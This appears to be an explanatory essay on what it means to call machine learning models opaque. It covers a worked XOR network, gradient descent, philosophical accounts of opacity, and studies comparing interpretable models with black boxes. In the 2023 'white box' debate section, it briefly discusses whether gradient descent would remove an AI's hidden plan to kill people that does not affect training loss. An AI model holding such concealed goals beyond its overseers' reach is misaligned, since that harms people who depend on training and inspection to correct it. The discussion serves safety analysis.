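# Judging claims that trained machine learning models are opaque

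## What it means to call a trained model opaque

Machine learning is a way of making software in which a program adjusts a set of numbers until its outputs fit a collection of examples, producing a trained model. Lenders use such models to score loan applications, doctors use them to help with diagnoses, and chatbots run on very large ones that predict text. People often call these models opaque, or "black boxes", meaning that anyone with access can see the inputs and outputs but not why a given input leads to a given output.

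People call a trained model "opaque" in several different situations. A bank may keep its model secret, an applicant may lack the mathematics to understand it, or the engineers who built it may be unable to explain what it does, even with full access to it. Judging a claim that "nobody understands" a model therefore starts with establishing what the model contains, who doesn't understand it, and what they don't understand about it.

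### A network with nine parameters

Most of the models in dispute are neural networks. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) works through one small enough to write out in full. It has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output, and it computes "exclusive or", which means the output should be 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise.

A neuron is a single unit of calculation. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function. The function here is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. With x₁ and x₂ for the inputs, h₁ and h₂ for the hidden neurons and y for the output, the whole network is:

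h₁ = ReLU(1·x₁ + 1·x₂ + 0)

h₂ = ReLU(1·x₁ + 1·x₂ − 1)

y = ReLU(1·h₁ − 2·h₂ + 0)

The six weights and three biases in these lines are the network's parameters, though many writers call all nine of them weights. The parameters stay the same for every input. The values of h₁ and h₂ are activations, which the network computes again for each input.

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
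| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Anyone who can multiply can check every entry. The table can also be explained in words. The first neuron counts how many inputs are 1. The second becomes active only when both inputs are 1, and the weight of −2 then cancels the count. "Both inputs are 1" is an example of a feature, a property of the input that a model represents internally. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, a chapter on training such networks, describes the same solution to the same problem, which is to add a feature that detects when the two inputs occur together.

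The nine numbers do not include that explanation. A reader has to supply it and cannot tell from the outputs alone whether it is right. A second network could have the hidden neurons h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and add them to get its output. It would give the same outputs for all four inputs, but the explanation would be false of it, because neither neuron counts anything or detects "both".

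The numbers also don't show why anyone should want this result. Suppose a lender sets x₁ to 1 for applicants who have another loan and x₂ to 1 for applicants who moved house in the past year, and refuses a loan whenever the output is 1. An applicant who has another loan but hasn't moved could recompute the refusal by hand in a minute, but still wouldn't know why either fact alone should count against a person when both together do not.

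For larger networks, we lack even a description in words. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, considers an image classifier with thousands of neurons. Given the weights and an image, a person could in principle trace every neuron's response through to the final label. It would remain unclear why the network classified the image correctly and how much each neuron contributed. Tracing one image would also leave the rest of the model unexamined. Creel points out that some paths through a program are easy to follow, such as the one that leads straight to an error message, but that being able to follow such a path doesn't make the program transparent.

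Today's language models do this kind of arithmetic with billions of parameters or more. People often cite that number as proof that no one could understand the models, though whether it proves this is a separate question.

### How training sets the parameters

Jurafsky and Martin's example has weights that somebody simply wrote down. In real networks an automatic procedure finds them. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, set out the usual method, gradient descent. The designers fix the number of neurons and their connections, and draw the starting weights at random. They also choose a loss, which measures how wrong the model's predictions are; lower is better. For each weight the computer then works out how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. This rate of change is the weight's entry in the gradient, and the weight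 takes a small step in the direction that reduces the loss:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

Suppose the weight from h₂ to the output in the first network above is −1 instead of −2. For the input (1, 1), the output is then 2 − 1 = 1 instead of 0. With squared error, the loss is 1, and its gradient is 2 for the faulty weight and 4 for the weight from h₁ to the output, which was already correct. With a learning rate of 0.1, one training step moves the faulty weight from −1 to −1.2 and the other from 1 to 0.6. If the remaining parameters stay fixed, the output for (1, 1) becomes 1.2 − 1.2 = 0, the correct value, but the output for (0, 1) falls from the correct value of 1 to 0.6. Later steps on other examples have to repair that error and may introduce new ones.

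Real training updates all the parameters at once, over a very large number of steps. People choose the data, the architecture, the loss and the learning rate, but nobody chooses the 0.6, and there is no design document that records its purpose.

### Opaque to whom, and about what

Philosophers discussed opacity in computer simulations before they discussed it in machine learning. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) gave the definition that most later writers start from. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". On this definition, the same model can be opaque to an applicant but not to the bank, and it can stop being opaque to the bank if the bank learns enough about it.

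Facchini and Termine report that most researchers in explainable AI, the field that builds tools for explaining models, implicitly treat opacity as an intrinsic property of a complex system. That view is hard to reconcile with progress in their own field, because a new tool can help engineers understand a network that baffled them before without changing the network itself.

The weak spot in Humphreys's definition is the phrase "epistemically relevant", which, as Stein and Raidl remark, writers often leave vague. If every multiplication is relevant, almost any ordinary program is opaque to everybody. The definition becomes usable once someone names the question to be answered, as Müller (2025) does in *Deep opacity in AI* with the example of a rejected credit card application. The person who asks "why?" wants a justification, meaning reasons that could be good or bad, while an engineer looking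 for a fault wants a list of causes. A workable definition therefore has to say that a model is opaque when a given person, with given access and tools, would find it hard to explain with respect to a given question.

*How the machine 'thinks'* (Burrell, 2016), whose cases include loan qualification and credit scoring, separates three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy, lack of technical training, and the scale and complexity of the model. When someone is refused a loan, the remedy depends on which of these makes the model opaque.

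When the opacity comes from secrecy, the bank could find out why its system refused the applicant, but it says only that "the system has decided". Müller calls this shallow opacity and treats it as a matter of power. The remedy is disclosure, either voluntary or required by law. Even quite simple models can be kept secret. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) gives the example of COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate the likelihood of reoffending. COMPAS is a black box to outsiders because it is proprietary, although, judging by its documentation, it is not too complex to follow.

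Suppose the bank publishes everything about its model, but the applicant cannot understand it. More disclosure would not solve this problem. Someone who can explain the model in plain terms would help, as would wider technical education over a longer period.

Complexity is the hard case because the bank's own data scientists can inspect every weight and still cannot give the applicant a reason. Burrell attributes this to a mismatch between high-dimensional mathematical optimisation and reasoning that people can follow. The bank can switch to a simpler model or try explanation tools. Creel describes one called LIME, which queries a model from outside and fits a simple linear model to its predictions around a single case. For the applicant, LIME might identify a short employment history as the main factor. LIME does not use the model's internal steps, so somebody still has to check that the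 explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches what the model computes rather than merely sounding plausible.

Müller also allows for "deep opacity", where even experts could not, in principle, know why a model gave its output. This is a far stronger claim than that the bank's staff cannot currently explain the refused loan. If the refusal were deeply opaque, no tool could explain it, and the bank would have to either make lending decisions without reasons or not use the model.

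Calling a model opaque is also different from calling it unreliable. Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers can rely on opaque methods to make images of black holes, provided that other methods independently check the results. A bank could likewise use years of repayment records to show that its model predicts defaults well. That would be a good reason to use the model, but it would not help an applicant find out what went wrong with their application.

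### The algorithm, the code and the run

Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency that even a skilled person with full access to a program may lack. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the program carries out, meaning the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowing how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowing what happened in a particular run, including the hardware and input data involved.

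A person can have any one of these without the others. Cosmologists knew what two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB, were supposed to calculate, but coding errors were discovered only when a team ran the same model on both and compared the results. Cosmic rays can flip bits and corrupt the data in telescopes that hang from high-altitude balloons, and reading the code would not reveal that this had happened.

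The loan could have gone wrong at any of these levels. The code might treat an empty income field as an income of zero, which a code review would find. Or the bank might have attached somebody else's debts to the application. It would then need the record of that run, but could correct the mistake without understanding its model. A subtler fault is data that are accurate but skewed. Creel's example is risk scores for criminal defendants that use the number of earlier arrests. If the chance of arrest for the same offence differs by race, the scores reproduce that difference. Examining the algorithm or the code won't reveal this, so somebody has to find out how the data were produced.

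If the records and the code are sound, only the rule itself is left to understand. For trained models, Creel distinguishes two algorithms, the one that guides the learning and the one that results from it. Engineers understand the first very well, since it is mostly the update rule given above, applied over and over, but they may have little idea of the second. People talk past each other partly because someone who says "we know exactly how it works" can be right about the training procedure, while someone who says "nobody knows how it works" can be right about the function it produced.

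### How a model learned, and what it learned

The philosopher Florian Boge drew a related distinction in 2022. As Doboszewski and Elder summarize it, one dimension of opacity concerns how a deep neural network learns and the other concerns what it learns. In the case of the refused applicant, the model might have learned to treat certain postcodes as a sign of low income. The bank can test for that on the finished model, for instance by changing only the postcode on the application. To investigate how training arrived at the model's weights, the bank could train it again from different random starting weights and see whether it still turns the same person down. If the decision changes from one training run to the next, the refusal was partly an accident, and the bank could not have learned this from any explanation of the one finished model.

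Philosophers have given the learning process less attention than finished models. Stein and Raidl compare training to complex natural systems such as the weather. They call its opacity learning opacity and trace it to three properties. The first is sensitivity to how designers draw the starting weights. In experiments they cite, changing a single setting of the random distribution decided whether a network's training settled down at all, and in others the choice of how to draw the weights changed test error by up to about 12 percentage points. The second is feedback. Each weight's step depends on the current values of all the others, as in the small example above, where correcting one weight shifted another that was already right. This makes it hard to find a useful formula for the whole course of training, so researchers have to generalise from experiments, with the usual statistical pitfalls.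 The third is sensitivity to the training data. When Koh and Liang altered one training image too slightly for the eye to notice, the retrained model's predictions changed on 16 of 30 test images.

Researchers have the data, the code and the exact learning rule, so this opacity does not come from secrecy. But according to Stein and Raidl, researchers cannot predict even roughly how training will go before they run it. The two conclude that some sources of opacity "may be irreducible", because removing them would change how such systems learn.

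The evidence shows that experts often cannot predict a training run today, but it gives weaker support to the claim that training is irreducible. Stein and Raidl suggest that coarser descriptions might work where fine ones fail. They give an example from ecology, where equations describe the rise and fall of predator and prey populations although nobody can calculate the fate of each animal. Their argument is also about how the weights change during training, and someone might be able to explain the final weights without being able to predict those changes. For example, if training had produced the nine parameters of the exclusive-or network, a reader could explain what they do without knowing any of the training steps.

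## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

In November 2026 the physicist Barak Shoshany asked the audience at a university's "AI Day" which groups fully understand how models like GPT and Claude work. The options included computer scientists, mathematicians, employees of the big AI companies, and the researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Shoshany answered that AIs are black boxes and nobody fully understands them. In a short talk the same day, James Henry argued that AI is not a black box but agreed that nobody fully understands it. Henry explains in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* (2026) that Shoshany's answer combined the claim that people cannot look inside the models with the claim that they have not finished understanding what they see there. The first claim is true only of people who don't have the weights.

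Before anyone can weigh the evidence for "it is a black box", somebody has to turn it into a claim that evidence could count against. Filling in four blanks turns the earlier definition of opacity into such a claim:

*For [whom], with [what access and tools], answering [which question] about the model is [how hard].*

A testable claim would be that the bank's data scientists, given the weights and a week to work, cannot use present methods to find out which facts in an application led to its refusal. To test this, someone could give them a few refused applications, wait a week, then change the facts they name and rerun the model to see whether the decision changes. No such result could refute the bare slogan "black box", because its defender can always switch to a different person or question.

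The two sides also have to agree beforehand on what counts as an answer. Stein and Raidl use a standard from the philosopher Johannes Lenhard. A scientist has a pragmatic understanding of a system if they can foresee its characteristic behaviour without exact calculation and can successfully intervene on it. An engineer who foresees that the bank's model will refuse people with short employment histories, and who can change that, meets this standard even if they cannot explain a single weight.

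Claims that a model is understood need the same details specified. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) describes neural networks as "fully transparent" mathematically but largely unintelligible in terms of the things they model. Both can be true because they concern different questions.

### Four strengths of claim

The last blank, how hard the question is to answer, can take four values. They run from the weakest claim to the strongest:

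| Strength | What would support it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet explained | A thorough search finds no explanation | One explanation that passes the agreed test |
| Expensive to explain | Records of what explanations of similar cases cost | An explanation at a much lower cost |
| Beyond present methods | Skilled teams fail with the best existing methods | A success with existing methods, at any price |
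| Impossible in principle | An argument that covers every method, including those nobody has invented | A success with any method, at any time |

Evidence for one of these claims gives little or no support to the next one down. A model may be unexplained only because nobody has tried to explain it. If someone has explained a model with great effort, that counts against the claim that explaining it is beyond present methods. The failure of every present method is only weak evidence that future methods will fail.

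*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) limits its claim to what its evidence can support. It judges that mechanistic interpretability, the research that explains a model's behaviour by finding the computations inside it, has so far provided partial explanations of relatively simple processes, but not of the models' higher abilities. This claim is about existing methods, so a new method could overturn it.

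Even in the philosophical literature, "impossible" can mean impossible in practice or impossible in principle. Humphreys calls a system essentially opaque to a person who cannot possibly know its relevant elements. But as Zednik (2019) points out in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Humphreys means practical impossibility, which depends on the person's limited time, money and computing power. Better tools could therefore make some essentially opaque systems explicable. Müller's "deep opacity" is a stronger claim, because even experts could not overcome it in principle.

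Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, does argue for a limit in principle, and calls the hope of completely explaining such algorithms "undoubtedly in vain". In one argument, Demichelis compares an explanation to a map. A map must leave things out to be useful, and in a story by Jorge Luis Borges an empire's full-scale map of itself is useless. An explanation likewise must contain less than the model, so it cannot be complete. If this argument is right, it applies to all future methods too, but only to the question "what is everything this model does?", which a refused applicant rarely asks. Demichelis also mentions an image classifier that confused wolves with snow because the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. Researchers could discover that without completely explaining the classifier.

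### What "interpretable" can mean

The opposite claim, that a model is interpretable, is often no clearer. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2018) complained that researchers wanted interpretability for different reasons, pursued it with unrelated techniques, and often declared their models interpretable without any argument. Lipton reasoned that either everyone agreed on a definition that nobody had written down, or the term was ill-defined and claims about it had a "quasi-scientific character". Lipton concluded that it was ill-defined, and distinguished three things people might mean by calling a model transparent.

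*Simulatability* applies to the whole model and means that a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time, as with the nine-parameter network above. Lipton notes that a large model can need little work for one prediction. A balanced decision tree, which sorts cases by asking yes-or-no questions, can have a million endpoints and still need only about twenty questions for any one case. A person could follow the tree's decision on any one case but could never take in the whole tree.

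*Decomposability* means that each of a model's inputs, parameters and calculations has an intuitive explanation, such as "this weight shows how strongly vaccination goes with flu". Lipton warns that such explanations are fragile, because the weight for vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model's inputs also include information about old age, infancy or weak immunity.

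*Algorithmic transparency* concerns training. Mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a unique solution for linear models, which add up weighted inputs, even for data nobody has seen yet. They have no such guarantee for deep networks, which have many layers.

A model can have one of these properties and lack another. A linear model with a hundred thousand inputs trains predictably, but nobody could simulate it by hand. The small exclusive-or network is easy to simulate and take apart, but training it from random weights is not guaranteed to find a solution. So the common claim that linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not is neither true nor false until the speaker defines "interpretable". Lipton asks anyone who calls a model interpretable to fix a definition and then show that the model meets it.

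### Different people, different questions

Zednik fills in the "whom" and "which question" blanks together, with an idea from the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished several levels at which one can explain an information-processing system. In the loan example, they give these questions:

| Question | Who mainly asks it | An answer in the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| What does the system do? | The clerk who enters the data | This income, birth date and address give a risk score of 0.794 |
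| Why does it do that? | The loan officer, the applicant, the regulator | The score tracks low income, or it tracks a foreign place of birth |
| How does it do it? | The engineers who maintain it | The model first sorts applicants into categories of its own, then scores them |
| Where does it do it? | Hardware engineers, sometimes people whose data it holds | These machines, in this country, process the data |

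Here, a "why" question is about which regularity in the world the system's behaviour follows, and Zednik points out that answering it means looking at the world rather than inside the machine. In an old and probably apocryphal story, a network learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones using photographs in which all the friendly tanks stood in sunshine and all the enemy ones under cloud. A heatmap, which highlights the parts of a picture that most affect the output, would probably have highlighted the sky. That would have been enough for an officer deciding whether to fire, even if nobody could say how the network detected clouds.

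Claims about how a network computes its answer can be just as testable. Hupkes and colleagues studied networks that read expressions such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7) from left to right and calculated the result. A network that solves the innermost bracket first should hold the intermediate result 2 − 3 = −1 after reading the 3. If it instead keeps a running total and flips signs as the brackets require, it should hold 5 − 2 + 3 = 6 at that point. The researchers trained a second network to read intermediate results from the first one's activations, and the results it read fitted the running total better.

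This result could have gone the other way, so it is evidence about how the network works. But Zednik notes that reading information out of a network in this way does not give researchers a way to change its behaviour, so the network might hold the information without using it. Bau and colleagues came closer to showing that a network uses the information it holds. In networks that generate pictures of churches, they found units that were active where the pictures had trees. When they ablated these units (switched them off), the trees disappeared and the quality of the pictures did not suffer.

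### Which properties make a network opaque?

People who call deep networks opaque attribute the opacity to different causes. In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2024) examines five possible causes and two kinds of opacity. A network is *inference-opaque* if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is *training-opaque* if those experts cannot say how, in general, its parameters came from its training data.

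To test whether a property makes models opaque, Søgaard takes a small model that everyone considers transparent, adds the property and asks whether the model becomes opaque. The starting models are a small decision tree and Naive Bayes, a classifier that estimates separately how strongly each feature points to each answer and then combines the estimates. Søgaard rejects the reverse test, removing the property to see whether the opacity disappears, because opacity could have several sources. For example, a book that is hard because of both its topic and its long sentences is still hard after the sentences are shortened.

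| Property | Meaning | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Very many parameters | Yes | No |
| Continuity | Calculating with continuous values, not discrete symbols | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | Effects that do not simply add up | No | No |
| Instrumentality | Hidden parts without a defined meaning | No | No |
| Incrementality | Learning from small batches in random order | No | Yes, unless the order cannot affect the result |

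Naive Bayes uses continuous probabilities, so continuity alone cannot make a model opaque. Nonlinearity is not enough either, since Søgaard describes a nonlinear tree that anyone can follow. It outputs 1 for red cylinders and blue boxes, and 0 for red boxes and blue cylinders. This is exclusive-or with the outputs reversed, which no linear model can compute. Hidden parts also need not make a model opaque. Physicists use mass as a single quantity although it is volume times density, and a hidden neuron that combines two inputs is no harder to understand.

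Size can affect inference-opacity. Suppose a classifier calls a 50-word film review positive because four positive words outweigh two negative ones. In a longer review it might be eight against four, and in a long enough one, nobody could hold all the words that matter in short-term memory. Training history cannot affect inference-opacity, even when it is impossible to trace. The values of a network's parameters, even if there are only two, may depend on the order in which it saw millions of examples, which its makers often don't record. But someone drawing random weights could, by an enormous fluke, produce exactly the same network without any training, and the two copies would be equally hard to read.

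The argument from size is incomplete, because a large model is inference-opaque only if nobody can summarise its computation. A model could have a million inputs, each 0 or 1, multiply every input by a weight of 1 and add the results. It would have a million parameters, but anyone could explain that it outputs 7 because seven of the inputs are 1. Søgaard admits in a footnote that some parameters play more complex roles than others, and the film-review argument also assumes that no short list of decisive words exists.

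The test can also miss properties that make a model opaque only in combination. If a network has many layers but is linear throughout, an engineer can multiply the layers together to get a single weight for each input. This doesn't work with ReLUs between the layers, because the effect of one input then depends on the others. Nonlinearity may therefore be harmless in a small tree and still make a large network much harder to explain. Søgaard responds to worries about combinations by arguing that many deep networks lack some of the five properties, and that the literature seems to contain no small inference-opaque model. Neither point shows that nonlinearity is harmless in a large model, and Søgaard grants that there is no proof that size is the only source of opacity.

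*Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) finds nothing mysterious in how people train networks. This is consistent with training-opacity, because the paper is describing the training procedure, whereas Søgaard asks how particular data led to particular weights.

Søgaard's phrase "upon inspection" also limits the conclusion to people who read a model without tools. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) drops that limit, citing Søgaard and one other work for the claim that any system based on neural networks is opaque "both in practice and in principle". Søgaard's article doesn't support the words "in principle". It describes a network's computations as explicit, so that someone could in theory print them all out, but "too complex" to grasp. As a remedy, it proposes approximating the network with a much smaller model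 and accepting some loss of faithfulness. Human memory will always be too limited to grasp every computation at once, but a good summary doesn't require that.

### The dispute over white boxes

The same words were central to a 2023 dispute about the risks of AI. Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, called neural networks "white boxes" because people have "full read-write access to their internals" and can analyse and manipulate them "at essentially no cost". Belrose contrasted them with human brains. Nobody can record all 86 billion neurons of a brain, let alone adjust its 100 trillion connections one by one, whereas gradient descent can adjust every weight in a neural network to suit any measure the developers specify. Belrose and Quintin Pope repeated the claim later that year in the essay *AI is easy to control*.

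In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Steven Byrnes (2023) asked both sides to stop using the terms "black box" and "white box". He fully accepted that developers can see all of a model's weights and activations and can run gradient descent on them. But he wrote that if a language model reliably answers "apple" to some prompt, it might take decades of work to find a satisfying, intuitive explanation of why it didn't answer "banana". If an aircraft tended to pitch left in low air pressure, by contrast, its designers could probably explain why fairly quickly.

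Nate Soares made a similar objection in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023), where he saw "a huge gap between having the weights and understanding what's going on in there". Pope replied that Soares had missed the point, which was that developers control a system better when their optimisation method can use its internals. Pope said this had almost nothing to do with interpretability.

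With the blanks filled in, the two claims no longer conflict:

- For developers with the weights, working out which small changes would improve a model's score on a chosen measure is cheap.
- For researchers with the weights, finding out why the model answered "apple" is expensive, and may take decades.

The small exclusive-or network shows how both can be true. When one of its weights was wrong, the gradient showed which way to change it, and nobody needed to know that the second hidden neuron detects "both inputs are 1". People can also explain things they cannot change, such as eclipses.

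Both sides sometimes claimed more than this. Gradient descent is easy to run, but that doesn't mean people can easily analyse a network in any way they like. Belrose also argued that gradient descent would detect an AI's secret plan to kill people and make it less likely. Access to the weights doesn't guarantee this, because the gradient reflects only what changes the loss on the training examples. If the plan doesn't affect that loss, the gradient won't make the plan less likely. Belrose's argument therefore also depends on the premise that gradient descent favours simple solutions and would remove a useless plan. That premise needs separate evidence.

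Byrnes's "decades" was a guess. Kaj Sotala commented on Byrnes's post that researchers would probably have a fairly rigorous theory and toolkit for such questions in less than a decade, but accepted the claim if "might" meant a probability of at least 10%. Since then, researchers at the AI company Anthropic have developed a method that represents the computation behind an output as a graph. According to *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026), they report interpretable graphs for about 35% of prompts. The graphs come from a simplified substitute for the model and leave out some of what the model computes, so they may not satisfy Byrnes. Still, they show that partial answers for some prompts did not take decades. The method's failure on the other 65% doesn't show that every present method would fail on those prompts, let alone that no method could succeed.

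### "Nobody knows how it works" as three claims

Suppose someone says this of a language model whose weights are public and which answers "apple" to a certain short prompt. Depending on what they mean, they could be making any of these claims:

1. *For engineers who can run the model as often as they like, finding out which words in the prompt led to "apple" is beyond present methods.* They can test this in minutes by deleting or replacing each word and running the model again. For many prompts the claim will turn out to be false.

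2. *For five researchers with the weights and the best published tools, finding the internal steps behind an answer is expensive: they will fail to do it within six months for at least half of a hundred prompts drawn at random.* An explanation counts only if it lets them predict how the answer changes when somebody ablates the parts it names, and if ablating randomly chosen parts of the same size does not have the same effect. The claim is false if they succeed with more than fifty prompts.

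3. *For developers with the data, the code and all the settings, predicting which of those hundred answers would change if they trained the model again from different random weights is beyond present methods.* The developers write down their predictions, train the model again and compare. They refute the claim if they clearly do better than someone who simply guesses that no answer will change.

None of these experiments could show that an explanation is impossible in principle, because that would take an argument about every possible method.

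## Choosing a comparison: simpler models and human beings

A claim that a model is hard to explain is a comparison. If five researchers needed six months to explain half of a hundred answers from a language model, that would show that language models are especially hard to explain only if the same people could explain something else faster. The template for stating such claims therefore needs a fifth blank for what the model is compared with, and the same question must be asked about both.

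In a fair comparison, both systems should do the same job about equally well, and the same people should answer the same question about each and face the same test. A thermostat is easier to explain than a chatbot, but it can't do a chatbot's job. For most models, the two serious candidates for comparison are a simpler model and a human being.

### Simple models that do the job as well

A model that people can read may predict as well as a black box for many decisions about bail, credit or medical care. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. The argument mainly concerns structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of ages, incomes and past convictions.

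Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, the US courts' secret risk-scoring program, which takes in more than 130 factors. Rudin compares it with a list of rules that a learning algorithm called CORELS found in data from Broward County, Florida:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
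- Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Broward County data, the list and COMPAS were right and wrong about equally often, both when they predicted an arrest and when they didn't. CORELS looks for the list with the lowest total of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of a rule. If λ is 0.01, CORELS adds a fourth rule only if the rule reduces errors by at least one percentage point.

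Anyone can apply the finished list in seconds, whereas COMPAS depends on people entering all those factors correctly. Rudin points out that typing errors have sometimes determined bail decisions. If clerks mistype one answer in a hundred, about 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one mistake. But while the list makes it easy to say what the model does, it doesn't justify the predictions to the people they affect. For example, it predicts an arrest for every 19-year-old man, including those with no record.

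COMPAS is also a poor example of a complex model that a simple one can match, because its opacity comes from secrecy. Rudin notes that experts designed it by hand, without any standard machine learning algorithm. The comparison shows that courts don't need the secret program for its accuracy, but not that three rules can replace a large neural network.

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants were supposed to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team instead entered an additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature, and won a prize. Rudin reports that interpretable models did as well as black boxes on these data. In an earlier project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by using the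 models' results to find and correct mistakes in the data.

Several of these cases come from Rudin's own work, so independent comparisons are valuable. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, in *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), trained three kinds of black box and four kinds of interpretable model on two public datasets. The tasks were to predict which of 1,044 Portuguese school students would fail and which of 21,613 houses near Seattle would sell for at least $645,000. They added a dummy classifier as a baseline.

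| Measure | Best black box | Best interpretable model | Dummy baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students: share of all predictions correct | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Students: share correct among the top-scoring quarter | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| Houses: share of all predictions correct | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Houses: share correct among the top-scoring quarter | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.20 |

The last measure matters if tax assessors have time to inspect only a quarter of the houses. Of every hundred houses they visited, the black box would have chosen about seven more correctly than the simple model. A claim that a simple model performs "as well" therefore has to name the measure. Babic and Cohen (2023) argue that in medicine and elsewhere, choosing an interpretable model sometimes means accepting a less accurate one, and that people should face this trade-off openly. Rudin's claim that the trade-off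 isn't necessary is consistent with such cases, although Rudin had not yet found a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box.

### Many good models for the same data

Rudin also offers a reason to expect accurate simple models in many fields. A *Rashomon set*, named after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event, contains all the models that predict nearly as well as the best one:

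all models whose accuracy is at least (best accuracy − ε)

where ε is a small margin that the researcher chooses. A finite dataset usually can't single out one model, so the set may be large and its members may make quite different predictions. A large and varied set probably includes models that a simpler function can closely approximate, and that simpler function may then belong to the set as well.

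Much of this argument is only probable. Rudin suspects that large Rashomon sets are common because very different algorithms often perform about equally well on the same data. This evidence is indirect, and a large set could still contain only complicated models. Even if a simple model exists, finding it can be computationally hard. CORELS needed less than a minute for the Broward County data, but only because its designers had proved theorems that let it skip most of the possible lists.

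Finding a simple model in the set does not explain the complex one. Suppose a bank has a neural network that classifies 90% of a thousand applicants correctly, and an analyst finds a short rule list that does equally well. Each misclassifies a hundred people, and if these are different people, the two models disagree about two hundred applicants. The bank could replace the network with the list, but it couldn't use the list to tell an applicant why the network refused them.

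Two models can agree on nearly every case and still compute their predictions differently. Rudin's example is an analysis by the news organisation ProPublica, which fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. The linear model used race, but Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS depends on race only through its correlations with age and criminal history. An equally accurate simple model shows that an organisation could have avoided using an opaque one, but it doesn't make the opaque model any easier to explain.

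### Testing whether people find simple models easier

Researchers usually call decision trees and linear models interpretable because of their form. Bell and colleagues tested this assumption on 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in real estate. Each participant used one interpretable model, either a decision tree or a linear regression, and one black box, a random forest that combines many decision trees. Some participants also saw the output of SHAP, a tool that estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction.

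Participants had to predict the model's output for a student or house and identify the feature that mattered most to the model overall. The researchers found no significant difference between interpretable models and black boxes, as groups, on either task. Participants rated the interpretable models as more confusing. Those who saw a decision tree often named the feature at its root as the most important, even though the instructions had told them how important each feature was.

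However, even the black-box participants in this study had some information about how their model worked. Everyone saw a summary of how important each feature was to their model, which gave the answer to the second task. For such questions, a good summary seems to have been enough, and the tree diagram or formula seems to have added little. The study did not test whether someone could find a fault in a random forest or explain how it combined its trees. Finding no significant difference between the two groups is also weaker evidence than showing that they are equal.

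Simple models usually have few features and visible workings, and either could make them easier to use. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, varied the two separately in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression. Some had a model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, while others had one with eight. Within each group, some saw the formula and others saw only the predictions. All participants saw the same apartments and the same rounded predictions, so only the presentation of the model could explain differences between the groups.

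In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and then saw twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed the model's prediction, saw the actual prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. Participants who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's predictions. But they followed those predictions no more closely than participants with the hidden eight-feature model, even though most participants would have done better to accept the model's predictions.

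The last two apartments were traps. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. One trap was an invented apartment of 726 square feet with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Its two extra bathrooms raised the predicted price by $700,000, as much as 700 more square feet would have done. People who could see the formula might have been expected to notice the problem, but they corrected the prediction less than people who could not see it. The later experiments looked for the reason:

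| Experiment | Participants | Change to the set-up | Effect of seeing the formula on correcting the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | None | Smaller corrections |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten, closer to the US median | Smaller corrections |
| 3 | 1,000 | Participants estimated every price before they met the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the participants got a warning about unusual apartments | Smaller corrections without the warning, no significant difference with it |

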